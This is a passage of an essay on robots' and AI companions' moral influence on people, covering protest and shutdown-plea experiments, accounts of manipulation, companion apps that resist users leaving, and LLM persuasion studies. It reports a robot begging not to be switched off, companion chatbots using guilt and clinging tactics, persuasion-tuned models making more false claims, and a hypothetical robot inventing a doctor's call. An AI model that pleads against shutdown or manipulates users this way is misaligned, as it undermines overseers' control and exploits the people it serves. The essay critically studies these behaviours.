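In *How Robots Can Affect Human Behavior*, Briggs and Scheutz (2014) asked students at Tufts University to give a small humanoid robot spoken orders to knock down towers of drinks cans. A hidden experimenter operated the robot. The students had to get it to topple at least one of the three towers and were told that more was better.

Just before the task, the experimenter left the room on a pretext, and the robot placed the last can on the red tower. It raised its arms, cheered, and told the student that it was very proud of the tower, which had taken a long time to build. When the experimenter came back and picked up the robot, it asked them to be careful around its tower.

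In the first experiment, the robot obeyed every order from ten of the students. With the other ten, it protested when they told it to knock down the red tower.

| Order to topple the red tower | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| First | Said, "Look, I just built the red tower!" |
| Second | Said, "But I worked really hard on it!" |
| Third | Said, "Please, no!", then knelt with its head in its hand and made a sobbing noise |
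| Fourth | Walked slowly to the tower with its head down, and sobbed again around the moment it fell |

All ten students who met no protest toppled the red tower, compared with six of the ten who met one. The paper reports this difference as significant, with p = .0433. Four of the 20 students spared the tower, and all four had heard the protest. If protest made no difference, the probability of that would be

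C(10, 4) ÷ C(20, 4) = 210 ÷ 4,845 ≈ .0433

where C(n, k) again counts the ways to choose k items from n. This is a one-sided value. But a protest could also make people more determined, much as Kim and colleagues suspect that some people resist a robot's advice. The mirror-image result, in which all four came from the group without a protest, is just as likely by chance. Counting both gives a two-sided value of about .087, which misses the usual threshold of .05.

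The evidence that the protest made people uncomfortable is much stronger. On a nine-point scale, students' comfort with ordering the red tower's destruction averaged 8.5 without a protest and 5.0 with one (p = .0001). Eight of the ten who heard the protest sent the robot to a different tower, at least for a while, and the other two had left the red tower until last. Some participants tried to bargain with the robot, although it supposedly understood only four commands, and one offered to help it rebuild.

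Two more groups followed, both with a protest. The paper gives conflicting counts for the first, which had 13 people. Eight spared the tower according to the results, which leaves five who toppled it, but the discussion gives six. Five is probably right, because the people who spared the tower gave the robot an average of 7.88 for cooperation, which eight whole-number ratings can produce (63 ÷ 8) but seven can't.

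The 14 people in the other group commanded a second robot that had watched the first one build the tower. It protested on the builder's behalf ("But Nao-7 worked really hard on it!"), and seven people toppled the tower. A robot's protest for another robot therefore seems to have worked about as well as a protest for itself, although a difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

### Wheels, written words and a missing comparison

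The same laboratory later varied the robot's looks and voice. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues compared the humanoid with a wheeled robot built on an iRobot Create, a relative of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz compared a spoken protest with one shown on a laptop screen, where a crying emoticon replaced the sobs.

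| Who protested, and how | Toppled the red tower |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 of 10 |
| The humanoid that built the tower (first experiment) | 6 of 10 |
| The humanoid that built the tower (second experiment) | 5 of 13, or 6 by the paper's other count |
| Another humanoid, for the builder (third experiment) | 7 of 14 |
| Another humanoid, for the builder (appearance study) | 9 of 13 |
| A wheeled robot, for the builder (appearance study) | 11 of 14 |
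| The builder, aloud (speech study) | 13 of 21 |
| The builder, in writing (speech study) | 10 of 21 |

Neither appearance (p = .4539) nor speech (p = .536) made a significant difference. *When Robots Object* concludes from a further analysis that speech is probably slightly more dissuasive, but in its raw counts, fewer people toppled the tower after reading the protest than after hearing it.

If we use the lower count for the second experiment, 61 of the 106 people who faced a protest toppled the tower anyway. All seven protest groups are compared with the same group of ten students. Even if a quarter of students would spare the tower without a protest, all ten in a group would still topple it about one time in 18. Protests probably save some towers, but these figures don't establish how many.

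It is also unclear which part of the protest matters. In every protest group, the robot gave a reason, displayed distress and delayed the task. Ten of the 11 people who spared the tower after a written protest said they did so because of the robot's reluctance, and only one mentioned its crying posture. After a spoken protest, four of the six who gave a reason cited the emotional display. One person in the appearance study "doubted that it would ever knock down the red tower", so for them the protest was a practical obstacle rather than a moral appeal. To separate these effects, researchers would need one group in which the robot refuses without a reason and another in which it gives a reason without crying. Briggs and colleagues acknowledge that both groups are missing.

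The experiments also give little evidence on whether protest makes people behave better. Briggs and Scheutz conclude that it can push people towards more ethical outcomes, but it is hard to see what was wrong with knocking down the cans. The robot lost nothing, and the students had good reason to think that toppling every tower would help the researchers. But they had little to gain themselves, and Briggs and Scheutz doubt that many would have spared the tower if doing so had cost them a sizeable sum of money.

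### Four ways to believe a robot

People can find a robot's distress "believable" in four senses, which Briggs and Scheutz label Bel1 to Bel4. The right-hand column applies each sense to a nurse who hears the care robot say, "Please do not switch me off for this."

| Sense | What it requires | The nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Bel1 | Behaving as one would towards a more sophisticated agent, whatever one thinks the robot is | Answers "All right, I won't" |
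| Bel2 | Having the inner reaction that a living creature would cause | Feels a pang of pity |
| Bel3 | Recognising what the display represents | Can tell that it is begging and not reporting a fault |
| Bel4 | Attributing the corresponding mental state to the robot | Thinks that it is afraid |

The nurse must first recognize the robot's sobbing, because she won't pity the robot if she mistakes the sound for a noisy fan. She can then feel pity without thinking that the robot is afraid, just as people cry over film characters they know are invented. She might leave the robot on to relieve the pang of pity, or because she would never ignore a person who spoke to her like that, and neither motive requires Bel4.

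Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes 40 volunteers who became physically agitated while watching videos of someone abusing a robot that cried and choked. According to *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, people often treat robots as if they had experiences, and even feel bad for them, whether or not they believe robots have mental states.

The tower experiments fit this view, though not perfectly. People rated the robot as more autonomous in the third experiment than in the second (7.2 against 4.9 out of 9), but they didn't spare the tower significantly more often. In the appearance study, people's choices seem to have depended more on what they thought the robot's job was than on how they saw its mind. Those who spared the tower and those who toppled it gave the robot similar ratings for being like a person. But when rating whether the robot was supposed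 to knock the red tower down, those who spared it averaged 3.9 out of 9 and those who toppled it averaged 7.7.

The exception is the second experiment, in which people who toppled the tower were more inclined to think, correctly, that someone was operating the robot by remote control. But they answered after the task, when having made the robot cry gave them an obvious motive to believe this. The same problem affects the answers about what the robot was supposed to do.

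Discomfort didn't reliably lead people to spare the tower either. Those who spared it and those who toppled it did not differ significantly in how much discomfort they reported. Discomfort might still have influenced some of them, but many people felt it and toppled the tower anyway.

Harm alone can make people see more of a mind in a robot. *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally* (Wieringa, Müller and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 429 and 677 participants. Participants read about a Dr Richardson who either maintained a robot called George or stabbed its sensors with a scalpel, and they credited George with a greater capacity for pain when it was stabbed. One theory is that people think of a wrong as involving both a wrongdoer and a victim, so when they see somebody act cruelly, they assume that the victim suffers.

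Wieringa and colleagues expected a stronger effect when the story described George as able to detect and show emotions, but found no evidence of one. In a preliminary test, readers rated even the emotional George's capacity to feel at only 3.25 out of 7. However, the story mentioned this ability without having George whimper, which might have had a stronger effect.

### Shaking a robot that whimpers

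Wieringa also tested the effect of whimpering in research for a doctoral thesis. Radboud University's *Can you feel sorry for a robot?* describes a test in which participants could shorten a boring task by shaking a robot for longer. Most had no problem shaking a silent robot, but chose the boring task once the robot made pitiful sounds.

Unlike the students with the towers, these participants had to put up with some tedium to spare the robot. The university's account includes no figures, so it doesn't show how much tedium people would accept, but it does suggest that people can still pity a robot when sparing it is a small inconvenience to them.

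### Asking not to be switched off

A robot appeals on its own behalf most directly when it asks not to be switched off. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, tested such a plea in an experiment with 85 people, nearly all students. Each spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter chose the robot's scripted replies.

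For some participants, the robot was sociable and talked about itself, claiming to have once eaten a pizza as big as itself. For others, it was functional and just recorded the answer and moved on. Afterwards, a voice from a loudspeaker told participants they could switch the robot off if they liked. In half the sessions, the robot then said, "No! Please do not switch me off!", and added that it was scared "it will not brighten up again".

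Thirteen of the 43 people who heard this plea left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who didn't hear it (2%). This is firmer evidence than the first tower experiment provides (p < .001), but most people who heard the plea still switched the robot off. Of the 14 who left it on in either group, eight said they felt sorry for it and six didn't want to act against its will. Other reasons included curiosity, fear of doing something wrong, and the belief that they had a free choice.

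Horstmann and colleagues also timed how long people waited after the robot finished speaking before trying to switch it off. They excluded anyone who left it on.

| Earlier interaction | Average wait without the plea | Average wait with the plea | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | 4.28 seconds | 14.36 seconds | 10.08 seconds |
| Sociable | 5.05 seconds | 6.19 seconds | 1.14 seconds |

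The researchers had expected the opposite order, because a friendly robot ought to be harder to switch off. They suggest that people who had heard the sociable robot chat about its birthday were already used to emotional remarks from it. The functional robot had said nothing personal until it suddenly begged, so people may have needed time to reconcile the plea with their impression of it. On this account, the long pause reflects puzzlement more than sympathy. The stress results fit this explanation, since people liked the sociable robot more, and that liking went with slightly more stress after the decision.

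Participants wrote down their thoughts and feelings afterwards, but the paper reports only their reasons for leaving the robot on, so it doesn't show whether those who paused were puzzled. The standard deviation for the functional robot's plea was 15.39 seconds, larger than the average, so a few very long waits probably raised that average. People who liked technology hesitated longer over the functional robot, and some of them may just have wanted to see what it would do next. The sociable robot's average excludes people who left it on, and its plea may have persuaded the most hesitant people to do so. This probably explains little of the difference between the robots, because the style of interaction had no significant effect on whether people switched the robot off.

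The experimenter also did nothing to counter the plea, having only offered a choice. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bartneck, Rosalia and others, who repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. Participants believed they were giving the robot electric shocks, and the experimenter urged them on when they wanted to stop. They felt sorry for the robot, but all of them went up to the maximum of 450 volts, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with a human victim. A carer whose manager has told her to falsify a record is also under pressure, so a robot's distress may fail to sway her when she most needs a reason to refuse.

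Children may take a robot's objections more seriously. In a 2012 study by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 90 children aged 9, 12 and 15 played with a humanoid robot called Robovie until an adult interrupted its turn in a game and put it in a closet, despite its protests. In interviews, most of the children said that Robovie had feelings and could be a friend. They thought it deserved fair treatment and that nobody should harm it psychologically, but also that people could buy and sell it. The 15-year-olds were less likely than the younger children to see it as a social and moral being. Because the adult made the decision, the study does not show whether Robovie's protests would have stopped the children from putting it away themselves.

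### Guilt and anger

A robot can make people feel guilty without pretending to suffer. In *The Effectiveness of Robot-Enacted Messages* (2022), 206 students in Sydney imagined being tired and chose one of two invented energy drinks from a vending machine. A small humanoid robot next to the machine then gave them a health message based on guilt, humour or plain information. The guilt message was more likely to change their choice, while the humorous one seemed less manipulative.

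Nobody bought or drank anything, and the students had an unusual reason to pay attention because they had a coursework assignment on how effective the message was. Still, guilt was the most persuasive appeal even though people thought a different one was fairest, so a company that measured only changed choices would pick guilt.

One advantage of guilt over a plea is that it can concern something real. Too much sugar, for example, is bad for people whether or not a robot mentions it. If the care robot reminds a carer that she promised the resident privacy, any guilt she feels is about the resident, but if the robot sobs that she has made it break a promise, she may feel guilty about the robot instead.

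Anger works differently because an angry robot accuses the listener. In online video experiments with ERICA, an android with a realistic female face, viewers rated displeasure and anger as effective responses to someone who broke a rule again after a friendly request. They also preferred these reactions when the violation affected other people, as smoking in a forbidden place does. This resembles the preference for firmer refusals of more serious wrongs, but the viewers were judging how a robot should treat somebody else, and a smoker who was the target of the anger might keep smoking.

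Robots can also express guilt. Science News' *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* reports on a simulation of simple software agents, rather than robots, whose programmed guilt made them punish themselves after harming others. In some populations this was a stable strategy that increased cooperation. People may do penance partly to signal that they won't offend again, and the signal is meaningful because they give something up. A robot that hangs its head gives up nothing. If it gave up its next charging slot to redo the work it had spoiled, its guilt would at least benefit someone.

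### Whether the distress is worth causing

Briggs and Scheutz defend displays of distress as a way to prevent harm. A robot that shuts down when given a wrongful order obstructs the person who gave it, but may leave her as determined as before. A protest gives her a social reason to reconsider. Briggs and Scheutz don't expect a protest to stop someone who has completely made up their mind, and they warn against assuming that results from an experiment with drinks cans would apply on a battlefield.

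The defence is strongest when a person is about to get hurt. If sobbing could stop a carer from hitting a resident, the carer's discomfort would matter little by comparison. But a calm statement might stop the carer too, and nobody has shown that sobbing adds anything. If a robot sobs over minor matters, its sobbing may also lose its effect when something serious happens. After only one meeting with the robot, people who toppled the red tower in the second and third experiments rated it more annoying than people who spared the tower did (3.4 against 1.6 out of 9).

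Most of Wieringa's participants thought that robots should react realistically to mistreatment, because the reaction signals that violence is not acceptable. Readers of the stories about George also thought that people who harmed the robot were less kind and helpful towards others. A whimper might therefore teach a child not to kick things that seem alive. But Wieringa and colleagues note that there is little evidence on whether cruelty to robots makes people more indifferent to cruelty to living beings. Instead of whimpering, a robot could object that kicks damage it and might break the arm that helps Grandma stand up.

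Briggs and Scheutz also name three drawbacks. One is that the display distresses people. After the third experiment, a participant wrote that they would spare the tower next time "because it made the robot cry". Results from Horstmann and colleagues suggest that people who have grown fond of a robot may find such moments more stressful, so in a care home the residents who most enjoy the robot's company would probably be the most distressed.

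Another drawback is one-sided attachment. People can put time, energy and attention into a robot that gives no affection back, leaving less for relationships with people or animals that can. Briggs and Scheutz point out that some owners become attached even to a Roomba, and that lonely people are more inclined to see human qualities in objects. A lonely owner might withdraw further from others and become lonelier. This worry is plausible for a care home, but single-session experiments can't test it.

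The last is misplaced concern, in which people put a robot's interests ahead of a living creature's. Briggs and Scheutz expected this to become a danger only as robots grew more humanlike. Wieringa and colleagues cite research in which people were less willing to sacrifice a robot to save humans if they credited it with feelings. Those dilemmas were hypothetical, and the stakes would be much lower in most real cases. For example, a nurse might spend two minutes comforting a robot while a resident waits for the toilet.

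Wieringa wants governments to regulate when robots may express emotions, partly because companies could exploit these expressions, but she opposes a complete ban. She argues that therapeutic robots might use emotion to help people work through difficult experiences. Emotional expressions also vary, and a cheerful greeting has few of the drawbacks of sobbing.

A sensible rule for the care robot would be to direct concern toward whoever might be hurt. If a carer is about to skip the resident's medicine, "She could be in hospital by morning" gives the carer a reason she can check with the nurse, which matters because the robot might be wrong about the medicine. "Please, no!" and a sob would make her feel sorry for the robot instead. The third tower experiment is mildly encouraging, since the robot that spoke up for another robot did about as well as the one that spoke up for itself. A proper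 test would have a robot speak up for a person, with sobbing in one group and without it in another.

Pleas not to be switched off are the hardest to justify. Staff may need to stop the robot because its battery is overheating or its arm has trapped someone's hand. In such cases, a plea would be dangerous if it persuaded three people in ten to leave the robot on, or if it only made people hesitate for another ten seconds.

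## When a moral appeal becomes manipulation

A nurse who leaves a care robot on because it begged her to may feel afterwards that it manipulated her. Whether she is right depends on what manipulation is, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Robert Noggle revised in March 2026, distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Most accounts it covers treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure.

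### Bypassing, trickery and pressure

If manipulation is influence that bypasses reason by never entering a person's deliberation, as people imagine subliminal advertising to work, then almost nothing a robot says is manipulation, because the listener has to understand it first. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum more usefully define manipulation as influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers misdirection, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. A broader definition counts every non-rational influence, but that would make dressing up for a job interview manipulation.

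Noggle's early account, from 1996, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. It holds that beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and groundless suspicion. A guilt trip is manipulative on this account if the guilt is excessive. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account but argues that it fails. One difficulty is that a teenager who nags for a new phone can be manipulative without tricking anybody.

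Nagging is easier to explain as pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. He isn't convinced he needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with her. She has made refusing unpleasant, but not unpleasant enough to amount to coercion. Most philosophers who defend the idea that manipulation is pressure think pressure is only one kind of manipulation.

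Michael Klenk focuses instead on the manipulator's attitude. In his view, manipulators are careless, in that they want a result and disregard whether their method shows the other person any reason for it. This account suits machines because it doesn't require a wish to mislead.

### Four ways to get a pill taken

Suppose that the resident tells the care robot one evening that she doesn't want her pill. The robot could reply in any of these ways:

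| What the robot says | Background | Hidden influence? | Trickery? | Pressure? | Careless about reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A missed dose could harm your heart." | True, and said because it bears on her choice | No | No | No | No |
| "Your daughter worries when you miss a dose." | True, but chosen only because it gets the most pills taken | Yes, unless she can easily find out how the software picks its lines | Only if it makes her feel guiltier than the facts warrant | A little | Yes |
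| "Your doctor rang and wants you to take it." | False | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
| "I'll be so sad if you don't." | The robot feels nothing | Only if she believes it | Yes, if pity is out of place | Yes | Yes |

Giving her the true reason about her heart isn't manipulation on any of the accounts. The invented phone call is manipulation on every account except the pressure account, because the robot attaches almost no penalty to refusing.

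The feigned sadness is harder to classify if the resident knows that robots have no feelings. People can pity a robot without believing that it suffers, so she might take the pill anyway. Nothing is hidden from her and she believes nothing false, although one could still argue that pity is the wrong response to a machine. Pressure describes her situation best, because she gives in when refusing starts to feel unkind. A manufacturer therefore can't justify the feigned sadness just by stating on the box that the robot has no feelings.

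The accounts differ most over cases where the software chooses a true sentence because it works. People often suit their arguments to their listeners. A nurse who knows that the resident cares more about her daughter than about her own heart might mention the daughter's worry, and most people would call that considerate. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", which sounds like what the software does. But Mills also defines manipulation as offering bad reasons disguised as good ones, and the daughter's worry is a good reason.

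The nurse would not have invented a phone call, even if doing so had worked better. Software built only to maximise the number of pills taken would have used whichever line scored highest, so its line was true only by luck. A developer could check for this in simulation by giving the software a false line that works better and seeing whether it switches.

Noggle lists several replies to the objection that software can't manipulate anyone because it has no intentions. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care over how their system influences people. The last reply fits this case well, because the company decided what the software should maximise.

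### Tests that each miss something

A designer or care-home manager who wants something quicker to apply than a definition could test whether the appeal would still work if the robot disclosed its method. The invented phone call fails this test, and the line about the daughter might fail too if the robot added, "I say this to everyone with children because it works." But a robot that asks about the pill every five minutes until midnight would pass, because it hides nothing and announcing its plan at nine o'clock would not make the repeated questions easier to bear.

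Another test is whose interest the appeal serves. By this test, a robot that pleads with a customer to keep paying for it is manipulative, but the robot that invented the phone call for the sake of the resident's health is wrongly cleared. Noggle imagines a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back. A friend who manipulates her into staying away may be justified, but an honest way would have been better. An appeal can therefore benefit its target, and even be right on balance, and still be manipulative.

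Another possible test is whether the person can refuse without a penalty. This test rules out sulking and threats to withdraw friendship. The phone call passes it too, since nothing happens to the resident if she refuses. She is free to choose, but has a false belief about what her doctor wants.

A final possible test is whether the person is a child or otherwise dependent. Less sophisticated people may be easier to trick, and lonely or desperate people easier to pressure. But people who aren't dependent can be manipulated too, as Iago manipulates Othello, a general. Dependence can also be used to justify more influence. Borenstein and Arkin, in *Robotic Nudges*, report widespread agreement that nudging is generally permissible with children and people of diminished capacity. If so, a resident's dementia would give the robot more licence to steer her, even though it also makes her easy to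 trick. It seems safer to treat dependence as a reason to apply the other tests more strictly.

### Robots that nudge people to be kinder

A nudge, in Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's sense, changes what people do without forbidding anything. For example, many cash machines return the card before the money so that customers don't forget the card. That nudge helps the person being nudged, but Borenstein and Arkin ask whether designers may build companion robots that nudge their owners to treat other people better.

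In one of their examples, a robot taps a parent who is working to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. In another, a robot smiles when children share their toys and looks disappointed when they don't. In a third, a robot finds a free evening in its owner's diary and suggests volunteering for an adult literacy campaign.

There is a reasonable case for such robots. People are forgetful and distracted, and often fail to do things they would be glad to have done. Adults sometimes lose their tempers when teaching children to share, which a robot need not do. An owner could choose which nudges to allow, which nobody can do with a friend. The owner could also switch the robot off, so its influence is easier to reverse than that of a drug meant to improve character. *Robotic Nudges for Moral Improvement through Stoic Practice* (2019) proposes that robots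 nudge people towards contemplative exercises that would, over time, help them extend concern to others. This partly avoids the worry about bypassing reason, since the person does the contemplating.

Using a robot to nudge rational adults toward moral behavior may fail to respect them, even with a good motive. Paternalism is controversial even when it protects people from themselves, and these nudges mainly benefit somebody else. Some people would see the nudges as tampering with who they are. A parent tapped by a robot may take it as an accusation of bad parenting. Ethical theories also conflict, so a designer has to choose which one the robot promotes. A company or government could also use the same methods to sell things or win votes.

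Borenstein and Arkin describe three levels of control over a robot's nudges. Owners could switch the nudges on themselves (opt in), have them on by default but be able to switch them off (opt out), or be able to avoid them only by not using the robot. Borenstein and Arkin leave open which level is right.

Letting people opt in answers most objections about respect, but those who most need a nudge towards kindness may be the least likely to ask for one. Letting people opt out reaches more of them because they are reluctant to change a setting, but relying on that reluctance is itself a nudge. Calboli (2022) notes that scholars want nudges to be transparent to protect people's control over their own decisions. Transparency may be hard to achieve with robots, because Borenstein and Arkin suspect that subtle cues, such as posture, influence people more than a lecture does.

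A robot has to stand somewhere and use some tone of voice, so it will influence people whatever its designer does, but that is no defence of manipulation. Noggle answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a crowded train. Passengers can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival candidate out of the door. In the parent's case, the robot could say, "She has been on her own since four," which gives the parent a fact and leaves the judgment to them.

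### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

Companies already sell companions that try to influence people, though most are apps rather than robots. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six of these apps respond when a user leaves. A language model playing the user exchanged four messages with the companion, said goodbye, and recorded the reply, 200 times for each app.

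Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used a manipulative tactic, such as guilt, a tempting hint or a refusal to let the user go. The rates ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, produced none, so companions don't have to behave this way. The audit doesn't show how often people see these tactics, because many users leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of conversations with human users, only 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell.

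The researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which 1,137 people read a short exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The neutral reply in that experiment had slightly different wording.

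| Jessie's reply | Messages people then sent | Seconds they stayed | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 |
| Complains that it didn't get an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 |
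| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The promise of one more thing produced nearly 16 times as many messages, though this amounted to about three messages and 82 seconds. It worked by making people curious. Results were similar for conversations of 5 and 15 minutes. Anger explained some of the extra messages after the other tactics, as people stayed to tell Jessie off, but enjoyment explained none of them.

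Guilt didn't either, and the neediest of the five replies kept people for the shortest time. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt may need a closer relationship than people can form in 15 minutes. Politeness seems to have mattered more. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, 75.4% repeated that they were leaving and 42.8% answered politely, including some whom Jessie had "grabbed".

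Customers might punish a manipulative company if its tactic is clumsy, since readers of the needy and grabbing replies were much more inclined to quit. But the promise of one more thing, which worked best, made readers no more likely to quit, complain publicly or think the company deserved a lawsuit, even though they rated it as more manipulative than the neutral reply.

### Persuasion by weight of information

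These tactics rely on feelings and manners, but large studies of political persuasion suggest that language models change people's opinions mainly by giving them a lot of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and rate their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after.

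Models told simply to be as persuasive as they could moved opinions by an average of 8.34 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. A robot that tailors moral arguments to each resident may therefore persuade them less than one that sticks to the medical facts, though people may respond differently to arguments about medication than to arguments about politics.

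Hackenburg and colleagues compared models with and without personal information about the listener, and found that the information added only 0.43 points on average. Their comparison isolates the effect of the information better than a seemingly conflicting figure from a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues. As *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises that study, GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. This figure combines the advantage of having the information with GPT-4's advantage over a person.

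Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. The researchers also had a separate model pick the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open-source Llama models, this moved opinions a further 2.32 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average.

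Making more claims made the models more persuasive, and a model that makes more claims seems to get more of them wrong. But the errors themselves don't seem to have helped. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A robot maker could therefore insist on accuracy without necessarily losing much influence. A maker that rewards only persuasion, though, has no reason to insist on accuracy, which is very close to the carelessness that Klenk describes.

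Listeners are unlikely to correct the problem themselves. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found almost no relation between the share of a speaker's claims that were false and people's sense that the speaker had lied or made things up. The paper also cites evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't make it less persuasive, so telling the resident that she is talking to a machine would do little to protect her.

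Four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, compared AI models with human persuaders. The models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 6.6 pence. The fundraisers had to type, though, which may not suit people used to talking to donors.

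### When the speaker is in the room

A robot that speaks aloud loses much of this advantage. The unrestricted AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to roughly human length and speed, the AI did no better than debaters who had practised against it. At about 150 words a minute, a robot would need two minutes to say 294 words, and most residents would interrupt. It could still say 54 words in about 20 seconds, faster than the restricted AI.

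Unlike Jessie, the robot has a body. It can stand in the doorway, touch an arm, or wait beside the bed with the pill on its tray. Someone who is tired of Jessie can close the app, but the resident may be unable to leave the room and may need the robot's help to stand up. This makes pressure a much bigger concern. Jessie only pretended to grab people, but a robot that held a resident's sleeve to stop her leaving would be using force, which is worse than manipulation.

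Many researchers claim that talking robots are unusually persuasive. Williams and five co-authors argue in *Voice in the Machine* (2023) that a body encourages trust and compliance, while language makes a machine seem human and intelligent. They expect robots with both to attract far more misplaced trust than smart speakers do, including trust in the robots' ethics. This is plausible, but the article reports no new data. For moral influence, it relies on the experiment in which a robot asked which computer to knock over, and that experiment didn't compare the robot with a person or a loudspeaker asking the same question.

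Some evidence supports the claim that having a body adds to a robot's influence. Borenstein and Arkin cite a 2013 study to support the view that a physical robot has a stronger presence than an on-screen character and is more likely to have a lasting influence. *Exploring persuasive interactions with generative social robots* (2025) cites work in which robots engaged people better than voice or text agents did. But people can be engaged without being persuaded, and the same paper notes that researchers had not yet measured whether robots with language models change people's decisions.

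Wen, Kim and colleagues, in *On Further Reflection... Moral Reflections Enhance Robotic Moral Persuasive Capability*, also start from the claim of unique persuasive power, but their results give it little support. They repeated the word-counting task with 119 people, who watched a video of a robot reminding them to work carefully. People who went straight back to the task made only 0.2 fewer errors than before. Those who first spent at least six minutes writing about what the robot had said made 3.6 fewer. Everyone heard a reminder, so the writing alone might have made people more careful. If the robot's words did help, they did so when people stopped to think about them, so they didn't bypass reason.

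Other experiments with robots have had mixed results. A plea persuaded about three people in ten to leave a robot on, but moral advice didn't stop people cheating at dice, and a protest on a laptop screen saved about as many towers as a spoken one. Robots can influence people, but these results don't show that the same words are more persuasive from a robot than from a person or a screen. Researchers could test this by giving three groups the same true reason to take their pills, one group from a robot in the room, one from a tablet and one from a nurse, and counting the pills taken.

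A care robot could have a great deal of influence without being unusually persuasive, because it talks to the same person every night. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's effect on opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. That fading would matter less for a robot that repeats its appeal at nine o'clock each evening, because the effect would only have to last a day.

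## Who owes people the explanation

The resident may never meet the engineers who built the care robot or the manager who chose its settings. When it comes into her bedroom uninvited at night, she has nobody else to ask. Some people conclude that a robot should answer on the spot to the people it affects. Others hold that only humans can answer for a decision, and that a robot's defence of itself can shield the company that made it or the home that uses it from blame.

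### Explaining a decision and answering for it

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, takes the second view. He starts from two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle: a person must control what she does and know what she is doing. He assumes, without arguing for it in the paper, that machines can't meet these conditions because they lack free will and awareness. Responsibility for what a machine does then stays with the people who develop and use it.

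Most discussions of responsibility focus on whoever acted. Coeckelbergh adds the "responsibility patient", the person whom the act affects and who may demand reasons for it, so responsibility includes answerability, the duty to give those reasons. The home's manager therefore has reason to want a robot she can understand, both to know what she is doing when she uses it and to give the residents the answers she owes them. If she understood every weight in the robot's planner but refused to discuss them with residents, she would satisfy Aristotle's knowledge condition but not her duty to answer to the residents.

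On this account, the robot's own explanation only helps a human prepare an answer. The manager has to pick out what the resident wants and needs to know, and Coeckelbergh recommends asking the people affected what kind of explanation they want and need. She doesn't have to list every cause, because people don't expect that of one another.

It can be hard to work out which human should answer. Coeckelbergh describes a problem of "many hands", because many people contribute to a system over the years, and a problem of "many things", because a sensor from one supplier may fail in combination with software from another. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, separates three parts of responsibility that may also belong to different people: authorship of an act and liability for it, a duty of care, and an obligation to justify one's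 conduct with good reasons. The manufacturer might be liable for a faulty door sensor, while the nurse has the duty of care and the manager has to justify putting medicine before privacy. The resident can't be expected to work this out from her bed, so the home should name one person who will answer her questions and find out anything they don't know.

### The case for an answer from the robot

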